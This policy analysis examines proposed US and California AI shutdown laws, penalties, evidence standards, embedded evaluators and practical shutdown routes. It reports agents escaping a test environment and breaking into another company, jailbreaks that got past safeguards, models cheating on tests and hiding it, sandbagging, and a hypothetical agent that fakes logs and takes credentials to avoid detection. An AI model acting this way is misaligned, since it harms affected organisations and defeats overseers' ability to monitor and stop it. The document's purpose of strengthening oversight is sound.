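The bill may cover a model even if it has not been released. The requirement to offer a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company, and OpenAI meets it through the models it already sells. The definition of a covered system contains only the $100 million cost test, which an unreleased model can also pass. A court could find that the bill covers every model that belongs to a covered company and passes this test. It could also find that the bill covers only the models that the company offers to others and earns money from. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the bill.

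The testing exclusion is harder to overcome. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on the task it had set them, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing" that way. The Secretary could not resolve the dispute by rule, because the yearly review covers the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents.

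Even if the break-in had happened outside a test, the government would have to show that it was one of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI had prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation, and Thierer described the result as a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI didn't intend an attack on Hugging Face, but a company that wanted to avoid an order could say that its agents had pursued the intended goal by an unintended route. The bill is unclear about whether that would count as an incident.

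An order would also have come too late to stop the intrusion, because it has to name a company and the intrusion was over by the time OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. The Secretary could still have prevented a repeat by making OpenAI stop running the models until it had repaired its defences. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily, so an order would mainly have given outsiders a say in when it could resume.

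### What it would cost to refuse

A company that broke the bill's ordinary rules, for example by failing to maintain a shutdown capability, could be fined up to $2 million a day. The maximum for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would consider good faith and previous violations.

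These are large sums, but frontier developers have become very large companies. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. That is about $178 million a day:

$65 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $178 million

$20 million ÷ $178 million ≈ 11 per cent

A company of that size would lose at most about 11 per cent of its revenue while it defied the order, and about 1 per cent for an ordinary violation. If the forbidden model brought in more than $20 million a day, the company would earn more from it than it paid in fines. A smaller company would have much less choice. For one that only just met the $500 million test, the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue of about $1.4 million.

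The calculation is rough. The $65 billion is an unaudited figure that projects recent sales over a whole year. It is also revenue, and a company pays fines out of what remains after paying for computing power and staff. A fine of $20 million a day would be a much heavier burden on a developer with little or no profit than the 11 per cent figure suggests. But a halt might affect only one of the developer's models, and customers might switch to another of them, so obeying could cost less than the halted model's full revenue.

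The European Union's maximum fine, 3 per cent of annual turnover, would be $1.95 billion for the same company. The American fines would take about 98 days to reach that amount. The European fine is therefore the larger threat at the start of a dispute, but the American fine grows daily, which gives the company a reason to end the dispute. For the $500 million company, the European maximum would be about €15 million, less than one day of the American penalty.

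A company might have stronger reasons to obey than the fine. If the Secretary thought a company was violating the law or was about to, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to issue its own order. Executives who ignored that order could be jailed for contempt of court, which is harder to treat as a business expense than a fine. A company that openly defied the order might also lose customers, investors and employees. These pressures would probably be enough in most cases, but they would be weakest with a company that believed it was about to gain a decisive lead over its rivals, because it might expect to make up any loss later.

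### A power to stop training and internal use

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would cover more of a developer's work. Most of the bill concerns transparency and outside audits, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

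The Secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These thresholds are higher than the Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths and $100 million, but under this proposal the harm only has to be imminent.

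The shutdown power covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. It applies regardless of revenue, so a laboratory with no product would be covered. Officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which could become a problem as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice if there was no time to give it. The order would last at most 45 days. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, and the company could then go to court. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary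 could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it and, where a repair was possible, describe the repair. The Secretary would have to rescind the order once the company met the conditions and answer a request to do so within 14 days, whereas Anthropic had no similar guarantees in June.

A developer could not easily evade an order by renaming or altering the model, because the order would automatically apply to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's weights or answers. It would also bind anyone who knew about the order and helped the developer break it, which could include a cloud company that kept running the model. The Kill Switch Act has no equivalent provision.

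Under this bill, officials would have had a better claim to act on the July break-in. Section 8 covers internal use and does not exclude testing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, interprets the bill's reporting rules as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, because losing control of a model is reportable even if nobody is harmed. But a halt would require the Secretary to show that agents able to break into one company presented a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That argument was plausible in July, but a court might not have accepted it.

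Officials could also have tried to use section 8 against Fable 5. They would have had to explain in writing how the jailbreak put lives or a billion dollars of property at risk. Anthropic's main defence, that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities, might have helped it less under the bill than it did in public, because the bill excludes information already available in similar form only if the source is something other than an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic's other point, that the vulnerabilities were already known, would have helped it more.

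Section 8 would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore no longer do this with an export control letter, as it arguably did in June. Section 8 also seems to conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which would give Homeland Security a separate power over some of the same dangers. If Congress wanted both, it would have to decide which department was in charge.

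The penalties are tougher in one respect, because wilful defiance of an order would be a crime, with up to 10 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Executives could face prison however rich their company is. The separate daily fine for defying an order would be at most $10 million per violation, half the Kill Switch Act's figure if there is one violation.

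Critics who fear that shutdown laws will slow innovation have more reason to worry about this bill than about Lieu's. Reason compares kill switch legislation to American drone rules, which it says held back a commercial industry with years of approvals and paperwork. The comparison is weak for the Kill Switch Act because companies would not need permission to release a model, and some already have much of what it requires. A halt to development is more serious. OpenAI took 27 days in the summer of 2026 to go from its first warning about GPT-6 Astra to the start of the release, so a developer could lose its lead because of a mistaken 45-day order. The high threshold and the early hearing make such a mistake less likely but don't rule it out.

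### California's plan

California's recommendations come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November 2026 report that a state agency wrote with help from emergency planners and outside experts. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked in September how the state could make sure that someone could shut down dangerous models. The experts include Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies AI alignment and law, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

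Under California's proposal, state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect before any court reviewed it, although the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

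The least restrictive measure might be to block one dangerous ability or suspend one group of agents while the rest of the service keeps running. Requiring the least restrictive measure protects customers from an unnecessary shutdown, but the rule could be hard to apply during an incident. Officials might not know whether a narrow measure had worked until the system acted again. If they had to try each mild measure first, a fast-moving agent could spread in the meantime. A law based on the plan would therefore need to let officials act on their best estimate of what would work.

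The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not deal with the danger itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying to companies that refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* also includes companies that are unable to act, which need help more than an order to act.

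According to Al Bayan, the plan would require developers to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test the procedures and check that a model could not resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests are the best answer so far to Thierer's worry about false security, because a company would have to demonstrate that its switch worked. A test can still mislead if the model behaves differently in a real emergency, and Al Bayan acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable.

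The plan would also give California earlier warning by cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI research, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The Kill Switch Act has no such limit. Limiting this use of AI could matter more than the emergency power, since it would let the state slow a dangerous line of research before it produced a system that needed shutting down.

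California can act on its own against frontier AI developers partly because many of them are based there. Its courts could order a San Francisco company to stop a model running in Texas, and could punish the company for refusing. But California officials could not simply enter the Texas data centre and disconnect the machines. The developer would probably also argue that one state has no right to switch off a service used across the country.

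As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, so California might keep the emergency power but lose much of the evidence it would need to use it well.

### Will any of them become law?

The Kill Switch Act has supporters in both parties, including Republican co-sponsors Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

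There is little sign that a kill switch requirement will pass in time. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed one among the leading proposals but found no consensus on what a final law should contain. The annual defence bill often carries other measures through at the end of the year, but the AI provisions lawmakers were trying to add to it in November concerned chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

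The new Congress will be more favourable because Democrats will control both chambers, House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, and Moran will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is that a system can continue operating when a human tries to shut it down.

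President Trump remains the largest obstacle, since he favours letting the industry police itself and could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

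The FRONTIER Act may lose Republican support. Trahan has been rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues note that Politico reported she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu also insists that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

California could move first. Its recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

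## Who should decide that a system is dangerous, and on what evidence?

Each of the proposed shutdown laws would have an official decide whether a system is dangerous enough to halt. The June dispute over Fable 5 showed how hard that is, since the government and Anthropic had seen the same jailbreak but disagreed about what it proved. Four months later, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) still found it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch and when that would be justified.

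### What could trigger a halt

The earliest warning usually comes from a capability test, which measures what a model can do before anyone has used it to cause harm. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past each platform's safeguards in under 12 hours. They used the answers to assemble plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and judged the plans largely viable.

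That is weaker grounds for a halt than it sounds, because the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, which makes it hard to tell how much the models added. The office agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

A capability test can also miss a danger. Perez cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it. A model that deliberately does badly on a test could look safer than it is. Testers may also fail to find a weakness. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA, and the jailbreak reached the White House two days after the launch.

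Officials could instead wait until a model does something forbidden, such as leaving its test environment or switching off its own monitoring. They could confirm this from logs, without having to predict what the model might do later. But forbidden behaviour ranges from trivial to alarming. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the allegation is right and every such incident had required a halt, OpenAI would have been halted for much of the year, so a workable rule would need to rank incidents by severity.

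Evidence of actual harm is harder to dispute, but it comes too late to protect the first victims. Perez thinks existing institutions are fairly good at stopping a system once the harm is publicly visible. They do worse with small harms that add up, such as thousands of minor frauds, and with catastrophes that unfold before an agency or court can gather the evidence.

In a shutdown drill, the developer tries to stop a system within a set time, and inspectors check whether every copy has stopped. A failed drill is a different kind of trigger because it shows that people might not be able to halt the system in an emergency, but not that the system would ever cause one. The drill might fail only because a copy was running on an old server that nobody had listed. Drills also interrupt the service, and a system that stops in a drill might not stop in a real emergency.

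A failed drill and a capability test would be more convincing together than either would be alone. If a model can break into well-defended networks and its developer has just failed to switch it off on time, there is a good case for keeping it offline until the developer passes the drill.

### How often an alarm would be false

Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of the safe ones.

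| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Safe** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The test flags 67 systems, of which only 18, or 27 per cent, are dangerous. It classifies about 95 per cent of all systems correctly, but there are 49 safe systems for every dangerous one, so a small error rate among the safe ones produces most of the alarms.

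Whether to halt all 67 depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Call the cost of a needless halt C. Call the harm that a halt prevents when the system really is dangerous H, after subtracting the cost of that halt. Halting every flagged system is worthwhile if:

18 × H > 49 × C

H > 2.7 × C (approximately)

If a needless halt costs $1 billion and each dangerous system would do $10 billion of damage, ignoring the alarms costs $180 billion and acting on them costs $49 billion, so officials should act. If each dangerous system would do only $2 billion of damage, ignoring the alarms costs $36 billion, and acting on them costs more. An alarm that is probably false can therefore justify a halt when the possible harm is very large.

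The answer also depends on how common dangerous systems are, which nobody knows. If only 2 in 1,000 were dangerous, about 3 per cent of the alarms would be correct, and H would have to be about 28 times C. If 200 in 1,000 were dangerous, about 82 per cent would be correct. Two officials who accept the same test result could still disagree about a halt because they started with different beliefs about how dangerous AI is. A better test would narrow that disagreement but might not end it.

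A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous systems and 2 or 3 of the 49 safe ones, so about 87 per cent of the systems flagged twice would be dangerous. It would also wrongly clear about two dangerous systems. A company that repeats the same method on the same data will probably repeat its mistakes, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the second test.

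The second test takes time, and dangerous systems keep running during it unless somebody halts them. A short halt may be the best compromise. If losses from a halt are proportional to its length, a three-day halt causes a fifteenth of the losses of a 45-day halt, so much weaker evidence of danger can justify it.

### The developer has most of the evidence

Outsiders can test a released model, but the developer has the test scores for unreleased models, the training records and the logs of what its agents did. It also decides how to describe this evidence to the public.

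METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A 2 per cent measurement error could push that figure past two, so a rule requiring a halt at exactly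 two would depend heavily on who did the measuring.

METR separately spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Other researchers can't properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

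Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the removals. He said the evidence was commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to a government body or court that can keep it secret.

METR published its findings on the July models in November, almost four months later. A review published that late could support a decision about the next model, but an emergency order would need evidence sooner.

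### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, might shorten that delay because they would already know the company's systems when something went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI now have arrangements for them, though on different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their publications. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture,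 and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms are better than those of the earlier METR study, which McCandlish described as a separate project. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. An important difference is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its inspectors.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access or less independence from the company. The biosecurity group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but the two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.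 The evaluators are probably right, because a firm that hopes to keep selling Anthropic's products has a reason to avoid a finding that would take them off the market.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will study how models behave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and retest its monitoring. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

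These terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

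Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Still, Apollo will look at training, testing and internal use, which outsiders usually can't see.

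All these evaluators can examine systems and, within limits, publish their findings, but someone else has to order the halt. Perez wants the law to guarantee supervising authorities and independent evaluators access to the evidence needed to justify a halt. This guarantee would matter most in a serious dispute, when a company has the strongest reason to withdraw access it gave voluntarily.

### The government's own testers

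The obvious American body to judge whether a model is dangerous is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has done more than 40 evaluations, and Rasser notes that five leading developers have agreed to let it test models before release.

But the centre is small and struggling. Rasser put its staff at about 30 in July. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story reposted by HeadTopics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This might bring the centre more money and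 attention, but it would also make its findings easier to dismiss as political.

In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It had not published the framework by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the exact test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But a company needs to know what result would get its model halted, and it can't learn that from an unpublished framework.

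### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have faced a similar decision about a complex product whose manufacturer understood it best. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated afterwards that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

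A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China and Europe grounded the aircraft within two days, but the FAA said it had no basis to do so. On 13 March the FAA grounded it too, because the wreckage and improved satellite data suggested that the two crashes might share a cause.

The FAA used a statute that lets it issue orders immediately, without notice, when it believes an emergency threatens air safety. It didn't have to prove what had caused either crash. Boeing could have asked a federal appeals court to review the order, but supported the grounding instead.

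The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Before it could fly again, Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and change some of the wiring. Airlines had to retrain pilots and test each aircraft. Foreign regulators and a board of independent experts examined the design, and the FAA took public comments on its proposed conditions. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS before the aircraft entered service. The FAA had far more legal power than any AI tester has today, and it still depended on what the manufacturer's employees told it.

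### The deepwater drilling moratorium

The drilling moratorium was broader, and it fared worse in court. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. On 28 May, with oil still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. He relied on a law allowing the government to suspend offshore operations that threaten serious harm to people or the environment.

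His evidence was a safety report that his department had prepared in 30 days. Outside engineers had reviewed the report's technical recommendations, and several were angry that the report made it look as if they had endorsed a general ban. The department's inspector general later found that White House editing had created this false impression.

Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He thought the department had not explained why one rig's disaster justified stopping all the others. An appeals court refused to restore the ban while the case continued. On 12 July, Salazar replaced the order with a new moratorium and gave fuller reasons for it.

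Salazar lifted the second ban in October, seven weeks early. Operators had to meet new rules on well design and on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal an out-of-control well, and their chief executives had to certify compliance. It was the end of February 2011 before the department approved the first new permit for the kind of drilling it had suspended. So a halt can continue in practice for months after an official has formally ended it.

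The FAA could fairly easily justify grounding every MAX because the aircraft shared a design. Salazar had to show what connected rigs that different companies owned and ran. An AI order could fail because it looks excessive, if it halts every developer over one company's faulty safeguards, or because it looks arbitrary, if it halts only one developer when the same trick works on several companies' models. Officials would also probably have weaker evidence than a crash or an oil spill, because they would want to act before the first AI catastrophe.

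### How officials could abuse the power

An official who can halt a company's main product can use the threat to win an unrelated dispute. The R Street Institute criticised the June order because it came without notice or published criteria and applied to a company already in a legal fight with the administration. The White House denied any connection between the order and that fight. But a connection was plausible because, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, a federal judge had already found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation.

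Written findings and quick access to a judge are the main protections against misuse of the power to halt a system. If officials must state the danger and the evidence for it, a judge can check whether they invented their reasons afterwards. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review followed by a temporary order, with a full written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

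A page of initial reasons would take a few hours to write, an acceptable delay in most emergencies. Judicial review need not delay the halt if the order takes effect first, but a company halted by mistake then loses money until the judge rules, which took 25 days in the drilling case.

Officials might also use a halt to help a company's rivals, knowingly or not. CEPA points out that Amazon, which complained about Fable 5, also competes with Anthropic, and the R Street Institute objected that the government left OpenAI's similarly vulnerable GPT-5.5 alone. Rasser remarks that the outcome depended on which chief executive had which secretary's phone number. Companies should still be able to report dangers in each other's products, since they are among the few organisations able to find them. But technical experts who can repeat the test on comparable models should review each report before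 a minister acts on it.

Independent technical advice is the slowest of these protections. Rasser thinks the agency could check one specific claim in 72 hours if it had already tested the model before release. Starting from nothing, the same work could take months. He would also let several accredited evaluators compete, fund the agency through Congress instead of industry fees, and give its leaders fixed terms so a president could not easily replace them.

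Secret evidence is a harder problem because officials may have good reason to keep it secret. Publishing a working jailbreak would teach attackers to use it. But a company can't fix or dispute a fault it hasn't been told about. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, even though the case concerned national security. Judges can also examine classified material in private. Separating the secret evidence from the rest might take days, so in an emergency it would have to happen after the halt.

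Expiry dates limit every kind of abuse, because officials must justify the halt again or let it end. They don't hinder the initial halt, but they can end a justified one too soon. The 737 MAX was grounded for 616 days, which under the FRONTIER Act's limits would have taken an initial 45-day order and then seven 90-day orders. A company could also delay handing over its data in the hope that the order expires, so the time limit should probably pause while a company withholds evidence.

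Officials who are friendly with a developer could also commit the opposite abuse by ignoring a real danger. Written findings help here too, if the law requires officials to explain why they refused to act when their own testers recommended a halt.

### Dividing the decision

The developer usually knows first that a system is dangerous and can stop it fastest, but it also loses the most by stopping. A minister can overrule the company and answers to voters, who may want a halt. Frazier cites a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. A technical agency can better judge the evidence, and a court can better notice a political motive, but both need time.

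The standard of proof should therefore rise with the length of the halt. An alarm with only a 27 per cent chance of being right could justify a minister in stopping a potentially catastrophic system for three days, but it should not be enough for six months. To continue the halt beyond the first few days, the minister should need confirmation from technical experts outside both the company and the minister's office, and the company should be able to challenge the order before a judge.

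Not every finding needs a full halt. Rasser suggests that a narrow jailbreak might call only for a repair and closer monitoring, and that a more serious one might justify restricting who can use the model. Officials could use these milder measures on weaker evidence, because using them by mistake would do less harm.

The United States has people who could make the first decision that a system is dangerous, and courts that could review that decision. It lacks a technical check between those two steps. Today that check would fall to a testing centre that has no permanent director and has been informally told to report to the White House.

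## Can an ordered shutdown be carried out?

If a minister or judge lawfully orders a halt, and the system still runs on machines that somebody can find, the order has to reach someone who can shut the system down. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would need to know first: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure, how to contact its owner, and how to verify that the measure worked.

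There are six main places to intervene. The speeds below are rough and assume that the people in the second column are willing to act.

| | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Online service** | The developer | Seconds to hours | Every customer's work with the model | Send the model a request |
| **Accounts and credentials** | Each company that issued one | Seconds each, but perhaps days to find them all | Legitimate work through the same accounts | Examine login records |
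| **Cloud or data centre** | The company that runs the machines | Minutes to hours | Other customers, if the cut is too broad | Inspect the site and its usage records |
| **Network** | Internet carriers and the building's operator | Minutes per connection | Everyone else on that connection | Try to reach the machines from outside |
| **Electricity** | The utility, and whoever runs the backup generators | Seconds for the grid, days if generators take over | Everything in the building | Read the meters |
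| **Chips** | Whoever issues permission to run | Hours to days, in proposed designs | Everything on those chips | Compare permissions issued with chips in use |

### The developer, the accounts and the cloud

The developer can usually act fastest. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in under five hours, and OpenAI says it can cut off a research job in 35 seconds. Anyone with an account can check whether a public service has stopped, but not whether the developer has stopped using the model internally.

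Closing the service also doesn't stop a copy that runs outside it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives a hypothetical example. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model for private use, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false activity logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer's licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

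Someone could still limit what this agent does by revoking its credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let it into other systems. This is the most selective measure because it can, for example, stop the agent from moving money through a payment system while the rest of the firm's software keeps working. But each credential has a different issuer, and in the Brown example the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list. Login records can show that a known credential is no longer in use, but they don't help with one that nobody has identified. Colgan and colleagues say that agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

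The next company up the supply chain is the cloud provider or data centre operator. Cloud providers have cut off whole businesses before. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, and Parler was offline for around five weeks. A provider can also switch off particular servers remotely without affecting its other customers. It normally doesn't look inside the machines it rents out, so an order would have to identify the account or the servers.

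Turning off one server may achieve little, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. Axios reports that companies are therefore experimenting with several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would save the minutes it takes to wake an engineer and explain the problem, but it would act on false alarms that an engineer might have caught.

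Many data centres have emergency controls, installed mainly for fires and electrical accidents, that disconnect the computers from the batteries and generators as well as from the grid. A cooperative site manager could therefore stop a system that would keep running if someone outside cut the grid supply. If the manager refuses or nobody can reach him, a court can order him to act, but that takes time.

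### Cutting the network

A data centre with no outside connections can keep running a model, but customers can't reach the model and its agents can't reach anyone outside. Network cuts are attractive early in an incident because they are easy to reverse. The machines also stay on, so investigators can examine the system's working memory, which they would lose if the power went off.

Large data centres connect through several carriers so that one failure won't isolate them, which also makes them harder to disconnect from outside. Colgan and colleagues warn that officials would have to reach many private companies, that a single missed connection could defeat the effort, and that the relevant legal powers are untested, badly suited to the job, or both.

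In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect during mass protests. Most went offline within about half an hour, but one, Noor, kept its customers connected for nearly four more days. This happened even though Egypt had only a handful of major providers and its government wasn't worried about being sued. American officials would probably do better to have the operator unplug its own equipment.

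Outsiders can check a disconnection by trying to reach the machines, but this test would miss a private line or satellite link they didn't know about. How much a disconnection harms others depends on the building. In a colocation centre, where many companies keep their computers, cutting the shared connections might take a hospital's records offline along with the agent.

### Why officials can't simply cut the power

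Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could disconnect a data centre from the grid both quickly and lawfully. They rank disconnection last of six escalating responses, after monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, closing the data centre and cutting its network, because it is the costliest and least precise. If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect a court order to be the realistic route, with the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

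The five failure modes identified for an ordered shutdown include difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent might also use computers outside American jurisdiction.

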